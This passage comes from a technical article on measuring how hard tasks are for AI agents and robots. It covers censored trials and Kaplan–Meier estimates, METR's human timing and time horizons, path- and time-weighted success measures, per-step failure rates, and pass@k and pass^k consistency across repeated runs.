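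The full mean is out of reach, because an estimated 30% of trials would still be unfinished at 60 seconds and nobody knows how long they would take. The evaluator can instead calculate a mean restricted to 60 seconds, in which any longer trial counts as 60. It equals the area under U from 0 to 60:

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.30 = 36 seconds.

The estimator gets this number by assuming that the interrupted trial had the same prospects as the two others that were still running at 30 seconds. One of those succeeded at 40 seconds and the other reached 60, so the interrupted trial counts as 50 seconds on average, and the mean is (10 + 20 + 40 + 50 + 60)/5 = 36 seconds.

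These estimates are imprecise because there are so few trials. By the usual formula, the final value of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.24. Medians are also unstable when the success rate is near 50%. For task C, U drops to exactly 0.5 at 20 seconds, so the estimated median is 20 seconds. One more failure would have moved it beyond the 300-second timeout.

For C, the restricted mean is 20 × 1 + 280 × 0.5 = 160 seconds, the same as when the evaluator records the timeout as the time for each failed trial. The two methods agree when every failed trial runs to the same timeout, so the survival estimate is worth computing only if some failed trials stop early.

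### When an agent stops by itself

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that a trial stopped at 30 seconds would have had the same chance of success from then on as the trials that continued. This is reasonable if the trial stopped because the lab closed, but false if it stopped because the agent submitted a wrong answer, since that trial could no longer succeed.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose an agent submits a wrong answer after 15 seconds in nine trials and a correct one after 20 seconds in the tenth. If the evaluator treats the nine wrong answers as censored, the only trial still running at 20 seconds succeeds, so U falls to zero. The estimated success rate within 20 seconds is then 100%, although the agent succeeded in only one of ten trials.

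Agents stop by themselves often enough for this to matter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples of failed runs and attributed 16 of 32 by OpenAI's o1 model, and 8 of 31 by an older GPT-4 model, to abandoning the task prematurely. Robot testers also end trials early. Chan and Kao stopped a trial once the robot had reached a state it couldn't recover from, and its failures on the drawer task included pulling the drawer out of its slot.

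The remedy for a trial that ends in a wrong answer or an unrecoverable state is to keep it in the count as one that will never succeed. If the trial that stopped at 30 seconds in the worked example had ended with a wrong answer, U after the success at 40 seconds would be 0.40 instead of 0.30. The restricted mean would be 38 seconds, the same as if the evaluator had recorded the timeout as the completion time for both failures. Survival analysts call this kind of failure a competing risk because it rules out the event they are waiting for.

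Giving up is harder to classify. An agent may give up when it is close to success, but it is more likely to do so when a trial is going badly, so that trial was probably less likely to succeed than those still running. The evaluator can calculate lower and upper limits on the restricted mean without assuming how the trial would have ended. In the example, the restricted mean is 32 seconds if the trial would have succeeded right after 30 seconds, and 38 seconds if it would never have succeeded. When the two limits are far apart, the evaluator can't tell from the data how long the task takes.

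Aggarwal and colleagues rerun any trial in which the test equipment crashes. However, long trials are more likely to be interrupted by a crash than short ones, so if crashes are common, rerunning leaves too many short trials in the data. In that case, it would be better to treat the crashed trials as censored.

### How METR times people

Evaluators face the same problem when they time people. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long people take on software tasks that a model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long skilled people take on each task, but many human attempts fail.

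Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure at METR, collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take a few seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' success better. According to METR, the ordinary mean would give times about 25% longer.

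For seven machine-learning research tasks, participants instead had eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark for the models, so each task has a human time of eight hours. Fixing the time and measuring the score avoids having to decide how to time a failure, but it works only for tasks with graded scores.

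Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts for two reasons. They had too few attempts to estimate how people's chance of success on each task grows with the time they spend on it. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged such failures, because participants could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better.

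This is a good argument against the plain Kaplan–Meier method, since people who leave for an easier task are not a random sample of those still working. It is a weaker argument for dropping every failure. Someone who works for six hours without finishing has shown that the task can take longer than that, though an attempt abandoned after ten minutes shows very little. METR acknowledges that a survival analysis would give longer task times.

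Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. This bias makes the models' time horizons too short. Treating every failure as a lack of ability can also mislead. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human participants in the same way as for the models, they got about 1.5 hours, even though they were paying people for up to eight hours per task. They thought the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

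If nobody succeeds at a task, there is no completion time to average. METR's later set of 228 tasks typically had about four timed attempts per task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

The times are noisy even when people succeed. In an analysis of its own data, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts lie within about a factor of three of the task's true length. A two-hour task would often produce times anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours. The factor for the experts' estimates is four. If the errors are independent, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6. But METR worked out the "true" length from successful attempts, so the factor of three leaves out any error from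 ignoring failures.

Noise also creates a bias in the opposite direction. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to include ones that people happened to do slowly, so those times are probably too long on average. METR estimated that correcting for this could lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had tested at the time, by 25% to 40%, but stressed that the correction was very uncertain.

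On 29 November 2026, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that accounted for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks with only an estimated time. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%; Kwa and colleagues had predicted an increase. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

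The rate of progress was much less sensitive, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task's human time were too short by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too short by that factor as well, and the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. The public data can't rule this out.

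## Separating a long task from a hard one

Task B takes the fetching robot six times as long as task A, mainly because the object is farther away. An evaluator who concludes that B is six times as hard is making an error we call the distance confound, which is treating a longer time as greater difficulty when the task is only longer or involves more distance.

One way to correct for a task's length is to compare its completion time with the least time it could take. There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can rank A and B differently. Ignoring completion time doesn't remove the effect of length, because length also lowers success rates.

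### Distance and precision in one number

The best-known formula for the effect of distance on time comes from experiments on people. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, predicts how long a person takes to move a hand or a mouse pointer to a target:

movement time = a + b · log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. For a target 30 cm away and 2 cm wide, the logarithm is log₂(16) = 4. For a target 15 cm away and 1 cm wide, it is also 4. The predicted times are therefore equal, but the far target demands a longer movement and the narrow one demands more precision. A robot arm with slow motors might struggle with the far target, and an arm with a shaky gripper might struggle with the narrow one. Equal times would hide that difference from anyone who wanted to know which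 task suits which arm.

The law also shows that time need not grow in proportion to distance. Moving the 2 cm target from 30 cm away to 60 cm away raises the logarithm only from 4 to 4.95. For a robot driving at a steady speed, though, doubling the distance roughly doubles the time. A related rule, the steering law, covers movement through a tunnel without touching its sides. If the tunnel has a constant width, time grows linearly with length divided by width, so halving the width adds as much time as doubling the length. An evaluator has to know which pattern a task follows before correcting for distance.

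### Success weighted by path length or by time

Researchers in robot navigation have had a standard correction since 2018, when *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the primary measure of performance. Over N trials,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeds and 0 if it fails, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and Pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A failed trial scores 0, and a successful one scores up to 1. SPL remains a key metric in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

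An SPL of 0.5 can mean that half the trials succeeded by the shortest route, or that all of them succeeded by routes twice as long as necessary, as an example in *SmallPlan* (2025) shows. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful paths. *F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, 2026) tested an object-finding agent in three simulated environments, with 25 trials in each. The agent's success rate was 40% in RoboTHOR and 44% in ProcTHOR, but its SPL was 0.22 in RoboTHOR and 0.37 in ProcTHOR. Its successful paths were 55% efficient in RoboTHOR and 84% efficient in ProcTHOR. With only 10 and 11 successes, a few long detours could account for much of that gap.

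SPL can also improve while an agent gets worse at reaching its goal. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for a final stage without its reward for exploring. Its SPL rose from 7.6% to 9.8%, but its success rate fell from 30.8% to 26.6%, probably because it explored less.

To compute SPL, an evaluator needs a map and a way to find the shortest path on it. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 Minecraft tasks, represents the world as a grid of positions half a block apart and uses the search algorithm A* to find the shortest route through all the required stops in order. Both lengths in the formula are approximate, because the grid simplifies how players move and collide, and the benchmark estimates the agent's path from positions recorded about once a second. If an agent walked around a pillar between two recordings,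 the benchmark would measure a straight line through the pillar and underestimate the distance.

Even with perfect maps, SPL doesn't fully remove the effect of length. If a robot travels 2 metres further than necessary, its SPL is 5/7 = 0.71 on a 5-metre route but 50/52 = 0.96 on a 50-metre route. For this reason, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) advises against using SPL to compare datasets, or parts of one dataset, whose shortest paths differ greatly in length. SPL is therefore a poor way to compare A with B. It also ignores time spent turning on the spot, because turning doesn't lengthen the path.

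Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replaced lengths with times. For each trial, their measure is

SCT = S · T / max(C, T),

where C is the completion time and T is the reference time. Finding T takes a map plus a model of how the robot moves, including its top speed, its turning rate and the direction it faces at the start. Yokoyama and colleagues adapted a planning algorithm that samples random positions and connects them by the fastest arcs that avoid obstacles.

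The fastest route isn't always the shortest, because a robot that cuts close to every corner may have to stop and turn, while one that takes a wider curve can keep moving. Yokoyama and colleagues compared two such agents in a real apartment, running each agent three times on each of two routes. The agent that could curve averaged 48 seconds, and the one that had to stop and turn averaged 74. The faster agent took a slightly longer path, so its SPL was slightly lower (89 against 91, on a scale of 0 to 100), but its SCT was higher (57 against 37). *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar conflict. Agents with a freer choice of where to go next produced paths that a robot could execute faster, but agents limited to small fixed steps could score better because they stayed closer to the shortest path.

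Yokoyama and colleagues also considered reporting the average completion time of successful trials, but rejected it for two reasons. You can't tell from an average of 74 seconds how close the robot came to its best possible time. And if one dataset has larger buildings than another, its average will probably be longer even if the robot drives equally well, which is the distance confound again. When they compared six agents with different success rates, they also calculated SCT on only the 87% of trials that all six completed, so that the scores wouldn't depend partly on which trials each agent had failed.

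For the fetching robot, SCT is 15/20 = 0.75 on task A, 100/120 = 0.83 on B, and 0.375 on both C and D. B looks like the easiest of the four tasks by SCT, although it looked like the hardest by raw time.

### Three corrections that disagree about A and B

B's high SCT comes from dividing by the reference time, and other corrections give a different order. Suppose the robot spends the first 4 seconds of every trial working out where it is. The reference time doesn't include those seconds.

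| Correction | A | B | Looks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time ÷ reference time | 20/15 = 1.33 | 120/100 = 1.20 | A |
| Time − reference time | 5 s | 20 s | B |
| (Time − 4 s) ÷ reference time | 16/15 = 1.07 | 116/100 = 1.16 | B |

The plain ratio is right when something slows the robot along the whole route. If thick carpet limits it to 80% of its top speed, every trip takes 1.25 times the reference time, whether the object is 10 metres away or 100. The excess in seconds would be ten times as large on the longer trip, so using it would again confound difficulty with distance.

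The excess is the right measure when a delay happens once per trip, regardless of the trip's length. If the only obstacle is a door that takes 5 seconds to open, the excess is 5 seconds on any route. The ratio would make the door look like a serious obstacle on a short trip and a trivial one on a long trip.

Subtracting a start-up time and then dividing is right when every trial has the same fixed start-up time and the remaining delays accumulate during the task. This probably describes most mobile robots and many computer agents, which must read the instructions and take a first screenshot before they can act.

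For A and B, the result depends on the size of the start-up cost. With a cost below about 2.4 seconds, A has the higher ratio, and with a larger cost B does. An evaluator therefore has to measure it, for example by timing the gap between the instruction and the robot's first movement. Another way is to run clear-path trips over several distances and fit the line

time = s + r × reference time,

where s is the start-up cost and r is the slowdown along the route. A and B alone can't settle the question, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points. The line through these two has s ≈ 2.4 seconds and r ≈ 1.18, which would make the tasks equally hard. With five or six distances, the evaluator can check whether a line fits at all. A cluttered task whose time lies well above the line then takes longer than its distance explains.

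None of these corrections separates C from A, because they use only the times of successful trials.

### When no one can compute a reference time

Calculating a reference time requires a model of the task, and nobody has one for folding a shirt or repairing an unfamiliar program. The usual substitute is the fastest successful time that any agent or person has recorded. This is usually longer than the true minimum, so the resulting ratios are too low. The error is probably largest on tasks that few have attempted, which would make them look easier than they are. The record also changes whenever someone beats it, so the evaluator should publish the value used.

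If the evaluator controls the task, it is better to keep the length fixed and change something else. Clearing the clutter from task C and rerunning it from the same layouts would show how much time and how many failures the clutter adds, without any reference time. If that isn't possible either, the evaluator can compare only tasks of similar length, or report a rough measure of length next to the time, such as the distance in metres or the number of fields in a form.

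### Longer tasks offer more chances to fail

Success rate confounds length with difficulty, just as completion time does. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each with probability p independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The success rate is then pⁿ. With p = 99%, the agent succeeds 90% of the time at a 10-step task and 37% of the time at a 100-step task, even though the steps are equally hard. To reach 90% on the 100-step task, it would need to complete each step about 99.9% of the time.

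An evaluator can reverse the calculation by taking the nth root of the success rate on an n-step task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of trials on a 10-step task and 60% on a 100-step task, its success rates per step are 98.95% and 99.49%. It fails about half as often per step on the longer task, but a user who needs the whole task done can still expect failure in 40% of trials.

The calculation treats every step as equally hard, which is often wrong. Language models' accuracy drops rapidly on long puzzles even when each step is simple, but *LEAD* (2026) found that the errors concentrate on a few hard steps. A success rate of 37% over 100 steps could come from 99 steps that never fail and one that succeeds 37% of the time. Removing half the easy steps would then leave the success rate at 37%. If every step instead succeeded 99% of the time, halving the number of steps would raise the success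 rate to about 61%.

Steps are also hard to count in software work, where a bug might take three edits or thirty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by how long a skilled person would take, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

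where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model would let evaluators correct for length simply, by counting a task as unusually hard if the agent failed at it more often than the agent's half-life predicted for a task of that length. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 of its half-life, which can be tested against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

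### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Later analyses counted against a constant rate. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a factor of about three. Then Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the overall length scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant rate. Ord put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time at one day's work would complete two days' work about 35% of the time, rather than 25%.

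The same curve can appear when the failure rate is constant within every task and some tasks are harder than others, so it doesn't by itself show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, for an average of 50%. If two-hour tasks are the same mixture at twice the length, and the failure rate within each task is constant, each success rate is squared, giving 81% and 1%. The average is then 41%, well above the 25% that a single constant rate for all tasks would predict, although the failure rate hasn't fallen within any task.

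Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. More data of the same kind can't show which of these happens, however accurate the curve. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, but only if we assume that the first part of a long task is no harder than a short task with the same content.

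### When length makes each step harder

Taking the nth root to correct for length also relies on that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the correction removes some real difficulty.

Zhao tested whether making a task longer affects accuracy on the same steps, using chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The model therefore did worse at the longer task partly because it made more mistakes on the steps that both versions shared.

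Three further experiments with new chains gave the same result. One used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause for both models. When Qwen3-8B had to calculate only 24 values but received lists of 48 entries instead of 24, its success rate fell by 11.5 percentage points, although the prompt was only 144 tokens longer.

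The experiments used arithmetic exercises, and the effect may be smaller or larger for agents that use tools. Still, it weakens conclusions about failure rates drawn from METR's data. Zhao also analysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For some of the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising rate. But those estimates depend on the same assumption that failed in the experiments, and it could also fail for METR's tasks, because a long software task might start with more files to read than a short one.

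*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes another way length can make each step harder. Over many turns, a language model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, so this probably doesn't explain Zhao's results, which came from reasoning models.

Something similar could happen to the fetching robot. Small errors in its estimate of its own position might add up on a long drive, making the estimate less accurate when it reaches B's object than when it reaches A's. An evaluator can check this with Zhao's design. The robot drives B's full route in some trials and only the first part in others, and the log records when it passes the point where the short route ends. If it gets there as quickly and as reliably in both cases, the extra length hasn't affected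 the shared part, and correcting for length is reasonable. If it does worse on the shared part when driving the full route, the correction would remove some of what makes B hard. For computer agents, the evaluator can record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint that the long and short versions share.

### Repetitive, obscure and confusing work on a computer

Office and software tasks are often long only because they repeat the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people or parallel copies of a model could share the work. The same goes for searching a text of 10 million words for a few facts. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only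 to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Under this rule, entering 200 invoices into an accounting program is as hard as entering one, even if it takes an agent 200 times as long. The rule also changes what counts as a success. If the agent enters each invoice correctly 99% of the time, it has a 99% success rate on 200 short tasks. If the evaluator treats the batch as one task that requires every invoice to be right, the success rate is about 13%. Likewise, if Tuesday's work in Ord's example doesn't depend on Monday's, it is more natural to treat the two days as separate tasks, each with a 50% success rate.

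METR's rule makes sense as long as the agent can start each piece afresh. If it has to do the whole batch in one session, repetition may add some difficulty. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B sets of independent calculations. The model got the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs when the set contained 24 calculations, but in about 96% when it contained 48. An evaluator applying METR's rule to the invoices should therefore test the agent on a full batch as well as on single invoices.

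Other computer tasks are short but hard. *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) grouped 154 Windows tasks separately by number of steps and by difficulty. The benchmark is old for this field, and the paper's own agent completed only 19.5% of the tasks, but the results for people are still informative. People working without help completed 74.5% overall. They did best in Windows utilities such as Notepad and Clock, at 91.7%, and worst in the media player VLC, at 42.8%.

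Several VLC tasks require an obscure change to the program, such as removing the cone icon from the start-up screen or hiding a toolbar. These probably take only a few clicks for someone who knows where the setting is, so counting the necessary steps would understate how hard they are. Other tasks look impossible, such as automatically matching a video's brightness to the lighting in the room. An agent gets credit on the benchmark for recognising that a task can't be done, which takes hardly any steps but may take a lot of searching.

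In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (June 2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues measured length and confusion separately. They built ten imitation websites and 1,800 tasks, such as finding a bag that meets certain conditions and adding it to the cart. Because they had a complete formal model of each site, they could calculate the shortest solution to every task. They also controlled the number of distractors, items that look right in the search results but turn out to be wrong when the agent opens their pages. Adding a distractor needn't lengthen the shortest solution, because an agent that happens to open the right item first can ignore the others.

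They then measured how often six agents found the right item before taking the final action. Every agent's success rate fell as the number of distractors rose from one to three. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept roughly 90% of their success with one distractor, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. Success also generally fell as the shortest solution got longer. The decline was fairly steady for Qwen3.5, but the two strongest agents kept up their performance at greater solution lengths.

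An evaluator who rated these tasks only by the length of the shortest solution could have missed the effect of the distractors. But Chung and colleagues' main charts break down results by one property at a time, so they don't show how much performance would still decline on longer tasks if the number of distractors stayed the same. Separating the two effects would require testing agents on short and long versions of the same tasks, each with few and with many distractors.

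The four robot tasks have the same gap, because none of them combines a long drive with clutter. The evaluator could add one that has the clutter of C and the long, clear drive of B. If distance only adds time, the robot should succeed at this task as often as at C. A lower success rate, over enough trials to rule out chance, would mean that the long drive makes the clutter harder to deal with.

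## Repeated trials and what an average success rate hides

Tasks C and D have the same success rate, completion time and reference time, so none of the measures or corrections so far can distinguish them. The robot has a 50% chance of success on every layout of C, while on D it always succeeds on half the layouts and always fails on the other half. This difference appears only when the robot tries the same layout more than once.

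If the robot makes four trials from one layout of C, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. For a randomly chosen layout of D, both chances are 50%, because all four trials give the same result. Retrying therefore helps only at C, but the robot is more likely to succeed four times in a row at D.

### pass@k and pass^k

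If an agent runs k trials from the same starting condition, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of starting conditions from which the agent can ever succeed, and pass^k falls towards the share from which it never fails.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators. For one starting condition with c successes in n trials, they are

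pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k),

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. With three successes in five trials, there are ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimates are 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.6² = 36% here, overestimates pass^k on average. For a layout with a 50% chance of success on each of five trials, the squared rate averages 30%, although the true pass^2 is 25%.

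The evaluator has to apply the formulas to each starting condition separately and then average the results. If all ten trials at D are pooled, five are successes, and the formulas give 2% for pass^4 and 98% for pass@4. Pooling the trials at C gives the same two numbers, which hides the difference between C and D that the measures should show.

pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the agent can really start again. Programming often meets both conditions, because a test suite can pick out the working version and the computer can restore the original files. A robot that knocks the cup over on its first attempt doesn't get the same layout for its second.

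Both measures also magnify scoring errors. If a checker wrongly passes 3% of failed trials, an agent that can't do the task at all would have a pass@10 of 26%. If the checker instead wrongly fails 3% of successful trials, an agent that never makes a mistake would have a pass^10 of 74%.

Some benchmarks use the name pass@k for a different measure. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 106 office workflows, took the best partial score from k attempts at each task, and averaged those scores across tasks. Across four models, the result was about 8 percentage points higher with three attempts than with one, and some models gained much more than others. But a best partial score can rise without any attempt finishing the task. In the main test, no model finished more than 3.8% of the workflows.

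### Variation within and between starting conditions

Let P be the agent's success rate from a particular starting condition, and p the average of P over all of them. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single trial's result is p(1 − p). It has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P.

The average of P(1 − P) measures how much outcomes vary across repeated trials from the same starting condition. The variance of P measures how much the success probability varies between starting conditions.

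The total variation is 0.25 for both tasks. On C, all of it is within layouts, because P is 0.5 for every layout. On D, all of it is between layouts, because P is either 0 or 1 for each layout.

The share of the total that lies between starting conditions, usually written ρ, is also the correlation between two trials from the same starting condition. It is 0 at C and 1 at D. It also determines how much more often two trials both succeed than they would if every layout were equally hard:

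pass^2 = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

An agent with a 50% success rate and ρ = 0.5 would therefore succeed twice in a row from the same layout 37.5% of the time.

The split depends on what the evaluator records. Suppose the robot fails at C whenever sunlight falls on the object. The failures look random if the evaluator doesn't record the light. Treating "sunny" and "shaded" as separate starting conditions makes C a task like D, whose failures have a cause that someone can fix.

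The same split applies to a benchmark in which each task has one fixed starting state. The tasks take the place of the layouts, and ρ measures how much of the variation lies between tasks. Most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks of this kind.

### How consistent agents are on the same task

Real agents fall between C and D. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed about half the time. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of these tasks would have given six identical results.

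"Always" here means in all six runs, so GPT-5 may still fail occasionally on some of the tasks in the top third.

Nguyen and Fithian found similar consistency in METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. When they grouped the runs by model and task, every run had the same result in 83% of the groups. Under the usual method, which predicts success from human time alone and treats runs as independent, only about 60% of the groups would be unanimous. The gap probably arises because tasks with the same human time can be much easier or harder for a particular model, and it doesn't mean that one run influences the next. Further runs of the same task then add little new information, so Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each run less weight when a task has many runs.

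Agents may be less consistent on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, and graded their difficulty in advance. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each problem. The last column of the table estimates ρ from their published counts, using c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)) as the variance within each task.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Mean success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | Variance between tasks |
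|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% | about 52% |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% | about 52% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% | about 17% |

All three measures rank the difficulty levels in the same order, but the gaps between levels differ. Medium tasks have about twice the mean success rate of hard ones, 1.4 times the pass@3 and five times the pass^3. An evaluator could defend any of these ratios as the measure of how much harder the hard tasks are, depending on whether the user can retry.

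The agent solved 11 of the hard tasks at least once, but the published rates imply that it solved nine of those only once. In a single run, it would have solved about five of the 11 on average. The estimate of 17% is uncertain because it depends largely on the one hard task that the agent solved in all three runs. The labels are also unreliable for individual tasks, since the agent failed 14 of the 32 "easy" tasks in every run.

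Agents with nearly the same average success rate can differ in consistency. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of each agent on 187 online shopping tasks. Qwen 3.6-27B with an added memory module averaged 39.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini without one averaged 38.5%. Each solved about 47% of the tasks at least once, but the Qwen agent solved 64 tasks in all three runs, while the GPT agent solved 52.

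Consistency also depends on the task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the share of setups that finished a task in some runs but not in others ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another.

### Why a steady overall score can hide unsteady tasks

Comparing total scores across several runs of a benchmark is a poor way to spot inconsistency on individual tasks, because tasks that fail in one run and pass in the next tend to cancel out tasks that do the opposite. If a benchmark had 500 tasks and every one were a coin flip, the standard deviation of its total score would be √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points.

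Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, saw this with a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1. They ran it five times on each of 16 programming scenarios with both a relaxed and a rude simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the automatic checks in every run, 16 passed in only some runs, and one never passed. The agent's overall quality score, which averages the pass rate with five ratings by a language model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose a mid-range model to expose the variation between runs. A much stronger or weaker model would probably have had fewer combinations with mixed results.

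Even so, the totals vary enough to mislead people who compare agents. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They tested three open models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and ran every setup ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could be luck. They estimate that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

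The results for two of these setups show how much their tasks vary in difficulty. The last two columns give the values that would result if every task had the average success rate.

| Model and harness | Mean success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@5 if tasks were equal | pass^5 if tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99% | 10% |

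Raising an average success rate to the fifth power would therefore badly underestimate how often these agents succeed five times in a row, and would make retrying look far more useful than it is.

Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs, which they attribute to rounding, the way servers batch requests and other technical details. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

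Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the nano-agent harness was 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who used zero to get less noisy difficulty ratings would have rated the tasks for a weaker agent than the one people use.

### Many runs of a single task

Large benchmarks usually run each task only a few times, so they show little of the range of results on each task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of a single task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw.

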